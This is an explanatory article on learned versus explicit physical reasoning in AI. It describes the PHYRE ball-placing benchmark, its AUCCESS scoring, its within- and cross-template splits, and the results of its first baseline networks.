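# Whether neural networks can generalise physical reasoning to unseen scenarios: PHYRE and related puzzle benchmarks

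## Physical reasoning, learned and explicit, and what it means to generalise

Physical reasoning is the ability to work out how objects will move and affect one another, and how to act so that they move as one wants. Researchers in artificial intelligence often study it with small puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a green ball sits near the right-hand end of a flat ledge, and an open cup stands below the ledge, a little to the right of that end. The solver must get the green ball into the cup by placing one extra ball anywhere in the empty space and then letting the objects move under gravity.

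Most people can solve this in a few seconds. The green ball will stay where it is unless something pushes it. A ball dropped onto its left shoulder would push it to the right, off the ledge and down, probably into the cup. The same ball dropped on the other side would push it the wrong way, and a very small one might barely move it. Someone who reasons like this also knows roughly what remains uncertain, such as whether a hard push could send the green ball over the cup. Qualitative physical reasoning means working out what kind of thing will happen (whether objects fall, roll, block, tip or touch) without computing speeds, angles or exact trajectories. People can do it in arrangements they have never seen before. Experiments can test whether neural networks trained on simulated physics can do so too, and the results are easier to interpret when compared with an older approach, in which researchers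 tried to write the knowledge down.

### Physics written as rules

Pat Hayes started the best-known effort of this kind in the late 1970s under the name "naive physics". *Qualitative Process Theory* (Forbus, 1984) describes its goal as representing the commonsense knowledge people have about the physical world. The work had some urgency because expert programs of the period handled problems that people find difficult, yet many failed on easier versions of the same problems. De Kleer's *Multiple Representations of Knowledge in a Mechanics Problem-Solver* addressed this with a program called NEWTON, which tried qualitative arguments first and used equations only when those gave no answer.

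The next step was a simplified mathematics. Brown and de Kleer (1984), in *A Framework For A Qualitative Physics*, let each variable take only a few values, usually +, 0 and −, and related the variables by equations they called confluences. Their example is a valve:

∂P + ∂A − ∂Q = 0

Here P is the pressure across the valve, A the area open to the flow and Q the flow, and ∂ marks the direction in which each changes. If the opening widens while the flow stays constant, we can infer without any measurements that the pressure must fall. Their program ENVISION analysed hundreds of electronic, hydraulic and other devices this way, using a single library of component models.

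A single library of rules can describe many devices only if each rule holds outside the device that first suggested it. Brown and de Kleer therefore required that the laws for a part assume nothing about how the whole device works. The rule "if the switch is on, current flows" breaks this requirement, because it holds for the light switches in an office but fails for two switches in series when one is open. The rule that carries over to other circuits is that current flows only if the switch is closed and there is a voltage to drive it. A neural network can go wrong in much the same way, by storing a regularity that held in every training example but fails in a new arrangement.

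*Qualitative Reasoning About Space and Motion* (Forbus, 1983) presented FROB, a program for reasoning about balls bouncing in a two-dimensional scene. FROB divides the empty space into regions and, for each type of motion, lists every type that could follow it. For example, a ball could fly down-left through a region and then collide with a surface. FROB uses the resulting network to answer questions such as where a ball can end up. For a ball inside a well, it reported that the ball was trapped and would stop at the bottom. When asked whether two balls named Fred and George could collide, it first listed the places where they might. After the user added that Fred never reaches a certain boundary, it answered no, because the two balls could then never be in the same place.

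In his later process theory Forbus wrote motion itself as rules with conditions. An object moves in a direction if it has a velocity that way and nothing blocks it. It accelerates in a direction if a net force acts that way and the direction is free. Applied to the ledge puzzle, rules of this kind would give roughly the following chain:

1. The ledge touches the green ball from below, so down is not a free direction. No sideways force acts. The ball stays put.
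2. The extra ball, placed above and to the left, has nothing under it. It accelerates downward until it touches the green ball.
3. The contact pushes the green ball to the right, where nothing blocks it, so it moves along the ledge.
4. Beyond the end of the ledge, down becomes a free direction and the green ball falls.
5. It lands in the cup, hits the rim, or misses the cup.

The chain ends in several possible futures by design. Forbus intended more precise information, such as the speed of the push, to resolve such ambiguities without overturning the conclusions already drawn from the rules.

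Somebody would also have to add a rule to handle the chain. Forbus's collision rule covers a moving object that strikes a fixed one, so he did not have to model the transfer of momentum between two moving balls, and FROB ignores rolling and sliding. Such gaps were a persistent problem. Davis (1988), in *A logical framework for commonsense predictions*, studied a single kind of question, what happens to one or two dice dropped inside a funnel, and found that its variants required a rich, interconnected body of geometric and physical knowledge. Forbus thought that listing every possible state was too burdensome outside very small domains, partly because each additional moving object multiplies the possible orders of events.

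### Knowledge stored in weights

A neural network instead learns its physics from examples. It computes its output through a long chain of arithmetic that depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program gives the network an example, perhaps a picture of the ledge puzzle with the extra ball in some position, and compares its output (such as 30 per cent confidence that the placement will work) with what actually happened. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many thousands of these corrections, the outputs are usually good for examples like those in the training set. The network is given no explicit rules about support or gravity, and researchers cannot simply read off from the weights what it has stored instead.

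A network's training distribution is the range of examples it trains on and how often each kind occurs. Training corrects only the errors the network makes on that distribution. Suppose the cup stood to the right of the ledge in every training puzzle. A network that had stored "a ball to the upper left of the green one works" would score as well on those puzzles as one that had stored something about contact and pushing. Testing both on a mirror image of the puzzle would tell them apart. Researchers call such a puzzle out-of-distribution because it falls outside the range or kind of examples seen in training.

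Learned physical knowledge consists of the regularities of motion that a network has stored in its weights through training on examples. Explicit physical knowledge is physics expressed as rules, equations or a simulator, whether the builders put it into the system or the system writes it out itself. A simulator is a program that computes how a scene moves from its starting state by applying fixed physical rules. Networks often train on scenes that a simulator produced, but their knowledge still counts as learned because after training they rely only on their weights.

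A simulator and a set of qualitative rules are both explicit, but the simulator needs a definite position, size and mass for every object and returns one exact future. The rules can start from a rough description and return a range of futures. The chapter *Qualitative Physics* gives the example of a robot pouring coffee, which should predict that the cup might overflow without spending time calculating the size of the puddle. On the ledge puzzle, the rules would identify the side on which to drop the extra ball, and a simulator would check whether a particular drop works.

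Some systems are partly learned and partly explicit. *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023) contrasts "interaction networks", which learn their physics engine from data, with an earlier model of human judgement, which used a hard-coded engine and was based on the idea that people run a kind of mental simulation. The builders of an interaction network still decide in advance that the world consists of objects and relations between them. The network learns only how the objects affect each other, and this division lets it handle new configurations of objects.

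### Four degrees of novelty

An animal or a machine can learn to solve a puzzle without being able to apply what it learned to the next one. In the paper on *PHYRE*, a benchmark of ball-placing puzzles, Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) cite earlier research in which four species of non-human primates learned to solve novel physics puzzles but struggled to generalise to related ones. Success on a new puzzle is stronger evidence of generalisation when that puzzle differs more from the earlier ones.

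The mildest change keeps the puzzle's design but varies details such as the length of the ledge, the distance to the cup or the sizes of the balls. A design that is varied in this way to produce many puzzles is called a template, and each puzzle is a task. Within-template generalisation means succeeding on new tasks from templates used in training.

A more demanding test measures combinatorial generalisation, the ability to solve puzzles that combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, a network trained on some puzzles with ledges and cups and others with seesaws might have to use a seesaw to tip a ball into a cup, an interaction that was not in its training puzzles.

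Cross-template generalisation is success on tasks whose designs are entirely new but whose gravity, friction and collisions work as they did in training. The boundary between this and recombination is blurred, because a benchmark that builds all its scenes from a few shapes can hardly produce a new design without reusing old parts.

The physics itself can also change, for example if gravity is halved or reversed. Forbus noted that a person would see at once that halving gravity alters one value in the equations, while reversing it also requires revising the qualitative rules. FROB could not work this out about its own rules, but a programmer can make either change to a simulator by editing a number. Whatever a network has stored about gravity is spread over its weights, so it cannot be changed this way, and a still picture of the ledge puzzle does not show that gravity is different.

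The first three kinds of change make no difference to a correct simulator, since the same laws apply to every arrangement, but a network has to be tested on each. In an early attempt, *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016) used a game engine to simulate 180,000 towers of two, three or four coloured blocks, half of them stable, and trained networks to predict from a single image whether a tower would fall. Their own network, PhysNet, also predicted where the blocks would be after one, two and four seconds. It reached 89.1 per cent accuracy on new simulated towers, against 50 per cent for guessing, and outperformed all ten human volunteers on the same test. On photographs of real wooden blocks its accuracy fell to 66.7 per cent, about the same as the volunteers'.

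They then left one tower height out of the training data. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on simulated towers for PhysNet and GoogLeNet, a standard image-recognition network.

| Network | Heights in training | Accuracy on 3 blocks | Accuracy on 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysNet | 2, 3, 4 | 87.9 | 84.7 |
| PhysNet | 2, 4 | 84.5 | 83.6 |
| PhysNet | 2, 3 | 87.4 | 77.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 2, 3, 4 | 86.7 | 82.3 |
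| GoogLeNet | 2, 4 | 82.0 | 79.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 2, 3 | 85.9 | 71.3 |

Both networks stayed far above chance on the tower height left out of training, so they had not simply memorised towers. Lerer and colleagues drew the same conclusion from a second test, in which they covered parts of the image with a grey patch and found that PhysNet's predictions depended mostly on the unstable joints and the blocks that kept a tower standing. Generalising to a height between those in training was easier than generalising to a taller one. PhysNet lost 3.4 points on three-block towers when they were left out of training, and 7.4 on four-block towers when those were left out. GoogLeNet lost 11 points on the four-block towers.

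The mechanics suggests a reason. Take a flat version of the problem, with n equal blocks of width w whose centres lie at horizontal positions x₁ to xₙ, counted from the bottom. The tower stands if, for every block i below the top one,

|(xᵢ₊₁ + … + xₙ)/(n − i) − xᵢ| < w/2

For a tower to stand, the average position of all the blocks above each block must lie over that block. This rule applies to towers of any height. A network that inspects each joint separately will get many towers right, but it will miss those in which every joint looks safe and the overhangs add up. Two-block and three-block towers never have three blocks resting on one. This explanation fits the numbers but goes beyond what the experiment tested.

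*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) called PhysNet an exciting step but objected that it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 scenes to learn a single judgement about a narrow range of towers. Lerer and colleagues largely agreed, writing that deep networks have trouble far from their training data because they must learn physics from scratch, while simulation-based models start with the physics built in. There is less agreement on whether PhysNet judged towers the way people do. Lerer and colleagues found that its confidence correlated fairly well with that of their volunteers (0.69 on real towers, 0.45 on simulated ones). *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* reports a later comparison, which concluded that such networks are more accurate than people but understand the towers differently.

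### Watching and acting

PhysNet's test was passive, because it only had to judge a picture. In a passive test, the system receives an image or a video and describes it, predicts what comes next or assesses whether the scene is physically possible. In an interactive test, the system acts on the scene, observes the result and, in many cases, tries again. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) surveys 16 benchmarks, of which eleven are passive and five are interactive.

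Acting requires reasoning from a desired result back to an action that would cause it. In a passive version of the ledge puzzle, the extra ball is already in place and the solver predicts what it will do. In the interactive version, the solver must find a placement that produces the result it wants, which means comparing many possible events, of which at most one will happen. A surface cue can be enough for prediction. If leaning towers usually fall, leaning is a decent predictor of a fall, but knowing this is little help to someone who has to steady the tower with one more block.

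A failed attempt is also informative. If the green ball flies over the cup, a person tries a smaller ball or a lower drop. A solver that moves on to an unrelated placement has not used what it saw, and a test with one answer per question would never reveal that. Some properties also become apparent only when objects interact. Melnik and colleagues separate variables visible in a single frame, such as size, from those that need a video, such as velocity, and from those that appear only when objects affect each other, such as mass or electric charge. Two balls may look identical but differ tenfold in weight, which becomes clear when one is knocked against the other. Forbus made much the same point in 1983, writing that few people would claim to understand an unfamiliar gadget just by looking at it, so they push and poke its parts and revise their theory.

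Interactive tests have their own weakness because they measure prediction and search together. A solver that predicts every outcome correctly can still fail if it never considers the right placement. The score also has to account for the number of attempts, because a solver with no understanding of physics can succeed by dropping balls at random until one works.

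## How PHYRE poses and scores a physical puzzle

PHYRE (PHYsical REasoning) turns puzzles like the ledge and the cup into a test with a fixed set of tasks and a single score. Bakhtin and colleagues built it at Facebook's AI laboratory and kept everything except the physics as simple as they could. A solver sees a plain picture, acts once per attempt and scores well only if it needs few attempts.

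### The world and the goal

A PHYRE scene is a flat box seen from the side. Gravity is constant and pulls downward, surfaces have a little friction, and objects collide without bending or breaking. The physics engine is Box2D, according to the software's page on the Python Package Index (PyPI). The simulation is deterministic, so the same placement in the same scene always has the same result. Scenes contain four kinds of body: balls, bars, standing sticks and jars (the cups of the ledge puzzle), which vary in size, position and angle. Static bodies never move, while dynamic bodies fall and react to collisions.

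The solver receives the scene as a grid of 256 × 256 cells. Each cell holds one of seven values, which appear on screen as colours:

| Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | Dynamic body that has to make contact |
| Blue | Dynamic body that the green one must touch |
| Purple | Static body that the green one must touch |
| Grey | Dynamic body with no part in the goal |
| Black | Static body with no part in the goal |
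| Red | Body that the solver has added |
| White | Empty background |

The grid leaves out exact positions, masses and speeds, on the grounds that people cannot perceive these directly either.

Every goal requires the green body to touch the blue or purple one for at least three seconds. Bakhtin and colleagues define a goal as a subject, a relation and an object, but touching is the only relation they use. The colours therefore express the whole goal, and the solver needs no language. A designer could put the ledge puzzle into this form by making the ledge black, the ball green and the cup purple. The three-second rule would exclude a glancing hit on the rim, but a ball that came to rest against the outside of the cup would count as a success.

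*ESPRIT* (Rajani, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a project that paired PHYRE solutions with explanations in words, reports that the engine computes 60 steps per second and stops after 1,000 steps, or about 16 seconds. Contact counts once it has lasted for 180 consecutive steps. The average task in the project's collection had 14 objects, and its solution involved 54 collisions. Human annotators marked about seven of those collisions as caused by the red ball and necessary for the goal, so a typical solution depends on a fairly long chain of events.

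### One action per attempt

The solver acts by adding red balls before the simulation starts. In the one-ball tier, PHYRE-B, an action is three numbers that give the ball's horizontal position, vertical position and radius. In the two-ball tier, PHYRE-2B, an action is six numbers, three for each ball. The radius also determines the mass, so a larger ball hits harder. If a ball would overlap another body or stick out of the box, the simulator rejects the action and the attempt does not count.

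After a valid placement, the simulator runs without further input from the solver until the scene meets the goal or time runs out. The solver then receives a result of success or failure and can view images of the intermediate states. After a failure, the scene resets and the solver can try again.

Allowing only one action also makes failures easier to interpret. After losing a game of Go, a program has to work out which of its many moves caused the loss. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that PHYRE avoids this problem, since the solver makes one move and sees its effect directly.

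Choosing that move is still difficult, because the one-ball tier offers about a million possible actions on a reasonably fine grid, and neighbouring ones can have opposite results. *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* (Girdhar, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with three attempts at a task much like the ledge puzzle. The first red ball is too small to knock the green ball off its platform. A larger one succeeds, but it fails when placed slightly farther to the left.

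Two balls make the problem harder partly because there are more possible actions. The *Author Response for PHYRE*, a reply to the paper's reviewers, explains that the two balls also have to work together, and that a solution involves more objects and more collisions.

### Holding out tasks and holding out templates

Each of the two tiers has 25 templates with 100 tasks each, for 5,000 tasks in all. Tasks from the same template share a goal. During training, the solver can run the simulator on the training tasks without limit, but it receives no solutions to them. During testing, every run of the simulator counts as an attempt. The solver receives all the test tasks at once and can attempt them in any order.

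PHYRE divides its tasks into training, validation and test sets in ten fixed ways, called folds. Each fold has 1,600 training tasks, 400 validation tasks and 500 test tasks, according to *DeepPHY* (2025), a later collection of physics tests that includes PHYRE. Researchers are supposed to choose a solver's settings using only the validation tasks, then retrain on the training and validation tasks together and report the average test score over the ten folds. Because everyone uses the same folds, differences between published scores cannot come from a lucky choice of test tasks.

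PHYRE splits its tasks into training and test sets in two ways. For the within-template test, every template contributes tasks to both sets, with an average of 64 training tasks, 16 validation tasks and 20 test tasks per template. For the cross-template test, PHYRE keeps each template whole, using 20 of the 25 for training and validation and the other five only for testing.

The within-template test is much easier than the cross-template test to pass without understanding why a solution works, because the solver has already trained on about 80 versions of the same puzzle. Bakhtin and colleagues note that each task needs its own solution, but that all the tasks in a template share a similar physical intuition and high-level strategy. A network that has learned to drop the ball above the left side of the green ball in similar pictures only has to adjust the position for a longer ledge or a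 bigger ball, which it can do by interpolating between training examples.

In the cross-template test, training included no pictures like this one. A stored placement is useful only if the network has connected it with something the new design shares with the old ones, such as how a ball landing on one side of another pushes it the opposite way. More training tasks per template would help with the within-template test, but would probably do little for the cross-template test, where the number of different designs matters more.

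The cross-template scores are less certain than 500 test tasks might suggest, because the tasks in each fold come from just five designs, and some designs are far easier than others. In the one-ball tier, even the score for placing balls at random ranges from 3.8 to 22.5 across the ten cross-template folds, compared with 12.8 to 14.3 across the within-template ones. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore compare two solvers fold by fold, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a statistical test for paired results.

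### How AUCCESS counts attempts

PHYRE's score, AUCCESS, puts a price on each further attempt. Let sₖ be the percentage of test tasks that the solver has solved within k attempts. AUCCESS is a weighted average of s₁ to s₁₀₀:

AUCCESS = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ, where wₖ = log(k + 1) − log(k)

With natural logarithms, the weight is 0.69 for k = 1, 0.10 for k = 10 and 0.01 for k = 100. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the score, because changing it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

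When we add up the weights, neighbouring terms cancel:

(log 2 − log 1) + (log 3 − log 2) + … + (log 101 − log 100) = log 101

Now consider one task that the solver first solves at attempt n. It counts as unsolved for every k below n and as solved from n onwards. It therefore collects the weights from n to 100, which add up to log 101 − log n by the same cancellation. Dividing by the total gives its contribution:

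1 − log(n) / log(101)

A task that the solver never solves contributes 0. AUCCESS is the average contribution of all the tasks, multiplied by 100.

| First solved at attempt | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.002 |
| Never | 0 |

Suppose a solver faces four tasks and solves three of them, at attempts 1, 5 and 50. The four tasks score about 1.00, 0.65, 0.15 and 0, which average to 0.45. The solver therefore gets about 45 out of 100, even though it solved three quarters of the tasks.

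Doubling the number of attempts needed to solve a task always lowers the score by about 15 points, because log 2 / log 101 is 0.15. The drop from the first attempt to the second is therefore the same as from the fiftieth to the hundredth. This fits the aim of rewarding solvers that learn efficiently, since a real robot could not make millions of mistakes before finding the right action.

The formula depends on the average of log n, so a solver that eventually solves every task scores 50 when the geometric mean of its attempts is about ten. Melnik and colleagues' rule of thumb, that a solver needing more than ten attempts on average will score below 50, is not quite right for the ordinary average. A solver that gets six tasks in ten at the first attempt and the other four at the hundredth averages about 41 attempts and still scores 60.

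Very different solvers can therefore get the same score. A solver could score 50 by solving every task on the tenth attempt, or by solving half of them on the first attempt and the rest never. In the cross-template test, the second pattern would mean that the solver's knowledge carries over to some new designs and fails completely on others, but the average alone would not show this. Zero is also not the chance level, since random placement scores about 13 in the one-ball tier and 3 in the two-ball tier.

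### Checking that every task has a solution

PHYRE's designers checked that its 5,000 tasks can be solved by having a program search for stable solutions. A placement is a stable solution if it solves the task and still does so after a half-pixel shift in any of eight directions. There were too many tasks to check by hand, and the program could not try every action because positions and sizes vary continuously. Requiring a stable solution excludes tasks that depend on one exact coordinate.

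They then asked what share of a task's valid placements are stable solutions. Call this share s. No amount of random sampling can prove that s is exactly zero, so they chose a very small number p₀ and sampled placements until a statistical test could reject one of two hypotheses:

- If the test rejects s ≤ p₀, the task counts as solvable.
- If the test rejects s ≥ 2p₀, the task counts as unsolvable.

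If the test rejects both, which is unlikely, the task also counts as solvable. The value of p₀ is one in 100,000 for the one-ball tier and one in a million for the two-ball tier.

By a rough calculation for the one-ball tier, if only one placement in 100,000 were a stable solution, the chance of finding any among the first 5,000 would be just under 5 per cent. Finding one that early is enough to call the task solvable at the usual 5 per cent threshold. If none turns up, sampling has to continue to about 150,000 placements before the task counts as unsolvable.

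Some tasks that pass the solvability test are still very hard to solve by random placement, because the test accepts a task even if only a few placements in 100,000 solve it. Bakhtin and colleagues designed the tiers so that random placement would need no more than 10,000 attempts on average with one ball and 100,000 with two. Rajani and colleagues found solutions for 2,441 of the 2,500 one-ball tasks and left out the other 59, which they thought might take more than 10,000 trials each.

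The designers used the same test to separate the tiers, requiring that fewer than half of the tasks in each two-ball template be solvable with a single ball.

The designers also had to check that solving one task in a template would not solve the others. If a single placement worked for 60 of a template's 100 tasks, a solver could memorise it and score about 60 on that template without looking at the picture. To look for such master solutions, the designers sampled a million random actions for each template and counted how many of its tasks each action solved. In a histogram of these counts, a master solution would appear as a bar far to the right. They acknowledge that tasks with the same design inevitably share some solutions. The two-ball templates generally require more varied solutions than the one-ball templates, so memorised placements should be less useful there.

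### No simulator inside the solver

A solver with its own copy of the simulator could test tens of thousands of placements and submit only one that works, so its score would depend on how long it searched. Bakhtin and colleagues calculated that a solver choosing from fewer than 100,000 placements per task, and always picking a working one if available, would solve every one-ball task and 95 per cent of the two-ball tasks.

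PHYRE's designers regard a solver as "violating the spirit of the benchmark" if it calls the real simulator, has PHYRE's physics written into it by hand, or uses a network that relies heavily on hand-coded assumptions specific to PHYRE. A solver may still train on any number of simulated runs and learn to imitate the simulator. The PHYRE paper recommends adding a learned model of motion, although the designers' early attempt could not make reasonable predictions more than a second ahead.

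The rule excludes most of the explicit physical knowledge described earlier. It would exclude an exact simulator, as well as a program like FROB if its builders extended it to handle PHYRE's jars and rolling balls. PHYRE can therefore measure how well learned knowledge carries over to new puzzles, but its rankings cannot show whether learned or explicit knowledge does better. That comparison requires other tests, such as the Virtual Tools game, which another group developed at the same time.

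PHYRE's ban on hand-written rules applies to rules "specific to PHYRE", so it may not cover a general rule about support or contact, which would hold in any scene. The software does not enforce the ban, and the package offers direct access to the engine. *Causal-PIK* (Parés-Morlans, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver that starts each task with nine noisy simulated placements, which do not count as attempts, and later simulates its five best candidates before choosing one. Its motion model is learned, but these extra simulations bring it close to what PHYRE's designers wanted to discourage, and a score obtained this way measures something different from the score of a network that has only its weights.

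### What the test can miss

The designers did not start from a list of physical skills and build templates to test each one. In the reviews NeurIPS (2019) published alongside the accepted paper, one reviewer objected that it is difficult to draw conclusions from the cross-template results without a description of the physics in each template. *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence* (Xue, Pinto and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a rival benchmark, argues more specifically that the training templates may not contain the physical rule a test template requires, so a low score may reflect an unlucky split.

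Averaging over ten folds does not fully resolve this objection. If only one template depended on tipping a seesaw, seesaws would be missing from the training set whenever that template was in the test set. The designers replied that a fixed list of skills would have limited the variety of puzzles. They also doubted that a list would reveal how a solver succeeds, since a solver can often complete a puzzle without using the skill it is supposed to test. Both replies are reasonable, but a failure on a new template remains hard to interpret, because the network may have failed to apply a rule it had learned or may never have had the chance to learn it.

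PHYRE also covers a narrow range of physics. Melnik and colleagues list only two basic concepts for it, collision and falling. They see PHYRE's simplicity as a strength, because a solver can concentrate on how objects move without needing elaborate vision or language. The designers similarly aimed for "the simplest benchmark that today's learning algorithms cannot solve well". But simplicity also limits what a network can learn from the scenes. In *Object-centric Denoising Diffusion Models for Physical Reasoning* (2025), Lange, Engelhardt and colleagues trained a model of motion on PHYRE and found the scenes challenging, partly because they cover so few of the possible interactions between objects.

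The PHYRE package includes tools for building new tasks with a richer set of objects and goals. *VisPhyWorld* (2026) uses PHYRE-style scenes with triangles and composite shapes, and separate three-dimensional scenes in which objects can hide one another. Its two-dimensional scenes still consist mostly of familiar parts, as all 191 contain a circle but only 12 contain a triangle.

PHYRE's scoring also fails to separate precision from understanding. Xue and colleagues argue that even a player who knows the right physical rule will need several attempts at a PHYRE task. The solvability check supports this, because a stable solution only has to tolerate a shift of half a pixel in a scene 256 pixels wide, and qualitative reasoning alone cannot locate a target that small. Someone who reasons correctly and succeeds at the fifth attempt scores 0.65 for the task, the same as someone who succeeds at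 the fifth by guessing.

Human results would help to show how much precision matters, but the original paper has none. In its announcement, the laboratory called the puzzles relatively easy for people but gave no measurements, and a conference reviewer suggested adding some. Parés-Morlans and colleagues later collected them from 50 people recruited online. Each participant explored the world in a playground, solved a practice puzzle, and then tried one task from each of the 25 one-ball templates. They had up to ten attempts per task and spent an average of 1.7 minutes on each task. They found the puzzles challenging, and their AUCCESS was 36.6.

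That figure is not directly comparable with ordinary PHYRE scores, because it averages over ten attempts instead of a hundred. The weights then add up to log 11, and a task solved at the fifth attempt contributes 0.33 instead of 0.65. On the usual hundred-attempt scale, human performance lies between about 37 and 67. The first ten attempts account for log 11 / log 101, or 52 per cent, of the weight in the full score. If the participants had solved nothing more after their tenth attempt, their full score would have been at least 36.6, because the share of tasks solved by then cannot be lower than the average over the first ten attempts. If they had solved every remaining task at the eleventh attempt, it would have been about 67. The closest comparison for a network is its cross-template score, because the participants were also seeing each design for the first time.

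## The first networks tested on PHYRE

Bakhtin and colleagues released PHYRE with results for five solvers. Each solver submits placements one at a time until one works or it has made 100 attempts. The solvers differ in how they order the placements, and none of them predicts how a scene will move.

### Five ways to order the placements

The random solver has no training and draws its placements uniformly from everything the tier allows. Its score sets the level of chance.

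Before the test, the memorising solver, MEM, draws 10,000 random placements, runs each on every training task, and ranks them by the share of tasks they solved. In the cross-template test, it tries the placements in this same order on every task, without using the picture. In the within-template test, Bakhtin and colleagues give it the template each task comes from, and it keeps a separate ranking for each template.

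The third solver is a deep Q-network (DQN), a kind of network that earlier researchers had used to play Atari games. In that work, Q is the total reward a program can expect after taking a given action. An attempt at PHYRE has only one action and one result, so Q is simply the chance that a placement will solve the task. The DQN takes a scene and a proposed placement and estimates that chance in three steps:

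1. An image encoder reads the starting scene, which arrives as seven layers, one for each colour. The encoder is a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. It turns the layers into a stack of coarser grids called channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern.
2. An action encoder reads the numbers that describe the placement. This is a small network with a single hidden layer of 512 units, and it outputs two numbers for every channel, a gain γ and a bias β.
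3. A fusion step replaces each channel F with γF + β. The last block of the ResNet processes the adjusted channels, and the DQN converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

Because the placement enters so late, the DQN can process the picture once and repeat only the final block for each candidate placement. Bakhtin and colleagues found that adding the placement earlier did not improve the scores, while adding it at the very end, after the network had condensed its grids into a single summary, lowered them substantially. That summary no longer records where each pattern was, so the drop suggests that the DQN relates the ball's position to the layout of the scene.

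For training data, Bakhtin and colleagues simulated 100,000 random placements on each training task and recorded whether each one succeeded. The final version of the network trains on 2,000 tasks per fold, which makes about 200 million simulated runs. For each example the training program computes a loss,

L = −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and ŷ is the network's output. If a placement works, an output of 0.9 costs 0.11 and an output of 0.1 costs 2.30. Ahmed, Bakhtin and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Reasoning Using Dynamics-Aware Models*, point out that this kind of training uses only the final result of a run. The simulator also shows how the objects moved on the way there, but the DQN learns nothing from that.

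Only 0.3 per cent of random two-ball placements succeed, so a network could keep its average loss low by always predicting failure. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore filled each training batch with equal numbers of successes and failures, and found this critical to the DQN's performance, especially with two balls. Balancing inflates the scores, so a placement that scores 0.5 has far less than a 50 per cent chance of succeeding. This inflation doesn't affect the test results, which depend only on the order of the scores.

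At test time, the DQN scores 10,000 candidate placements for each task and tries them in order from highest score to lowest. A failed attempt does not change the order.

The last two solvers, MEM-O and DQN-O, are versions of MEM and the DQN that keep learning during the test (the O stands for online). After each test task, MEM-O updates the success rates of the placements it tried, and DQN-O trains for some extra steps on examples from that task. Both keep these updates for the next task.

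### Familiar and unfamiliar templates

In the table, the first number in each cell is AUCCESS and the second is the percentage of tasks solved within ten attempts.

| Solver | One ball, within-template | One ball, cross-template | Two balls, within-template | Two balls, cross-template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.7 / 7.7 | 13.0 / 6.8 | 3.6 / 3.2 | 2.6 / 2.2 |
| MEM | 2.4 / 2.7 | 18.5 / 15.2 | 3.2 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 1.9 |
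| MEM-O | same as MEM | 22.8 / 20.1 | same as MEM | 4.9 / 3.8 |
| DQN | 77.6 / 81.4 | 36.8 / 34.5 | 67.8 / 74.9 | 23.2 / 22.4 |
| DQN-O | same as DQN | 56.2 / 58.2 | same as DQN | 39.6 / 41.6 |

The DQN solves about four in five one-ball tasks within ten attempts when the tasks are new but their templates are familiar, and about one in three when the templates are unfamiliar. For two-ball tasks, the proportions are three in four and a little over one in five. The AUCCESS gap between familiar and unfamiliar templates is 41 points in the one-ball tier and 45 in the two-ball tier. Girdhar and colleagues also found a gap when they later trained their own picture-only network for comparison, which scored 76.7 within templates and 40.7 across them.

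The DQN still does much better than chance on unfamiliar templates. It scores nearly three times as high as the random solver with one ball and about nine times as high with two. Some of this advantage requires no understanding of the scene. MEM ignores the picture and works from a fixed list, yet it scores 18.5 on unfamiliar one-ball templates, against 13.0 for random placement. Some positions and sizes evidently work more often than others in most PHYRE scenes, and the DQN could have learned the same preferences.

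MEM scores only 2.4 within templates, against 13.7 for the random solver, though it should easily do better than random with a separate list for each template. Bakhtin and colleagues do not explain the result. A score so far below chance looks more like a fault in how the solver built or used its lists than a fact about the puzzles. A reliable score would have shown how far a solver can get within a template by memorising placements alone.

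Parés-Morlans and colleagues tested volunteers who scored an AUCCESS of 36.6 over ten attempts, which allows a rough comparison with the DQN. The DQN solves 34.5% of tasks from unfamiliar templates within ten attempts, so its AUCCESS on that scale cannot be higher than 34.5. It therefore did worse than the volunteers, though perhaps not by much. The volunteers had only a short practice session, whereas the network had trained on the results of some 200 million simulated placements.

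### How much depends on the held-out templates

The one-ball cross-template scores average 36.8 but differ greatly between folds. The scores for PHYRE's ten folds, numbered 0 to 9, are below.

| Fold | Random | MEM | DQN | DQN-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8 | 20.6 | 43.7 | 68.6 |
| 1 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 48.7 |
| 2 | 18.2 | 20.0 | 43.1 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 22.6 | 43.9 | 60.0 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 11.6 | 22.8 | 49.2 |
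| 5 | 22.5 | 24.9 | 44.4 | 65.6 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 14.2 | 34.5 | 51.0 |
| 7 | 13.3 | 24.7 | 39.2 | 65.7 |
| 8 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 19.0 | 37.3 |
| 9 | 14.6 | 18.8 | 46.5 | 48.8 |

The DQN's score ranges from 19.0 to 46.5, depending on which five templates PHYRE holds out. When the test tasks come from the same templates as the training tasks, the score stays between 75.9 and 79.7. Scores on held-out templates vary even more in the two-ball tier, from 7.3 to 38.2.

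Difficulty explains part of the variation between folds, since both the DQN and the random solver do worst on folds 4 and 8. But the DQN scores six times as much as random placement in fold 4 and only about twice as much in fold 8, so what it had learned was also more useful for some new designs than for others. It beats both the random solver and MEM in every fold, so its transfer is very unlikely to be due to chance in how the folds were split.

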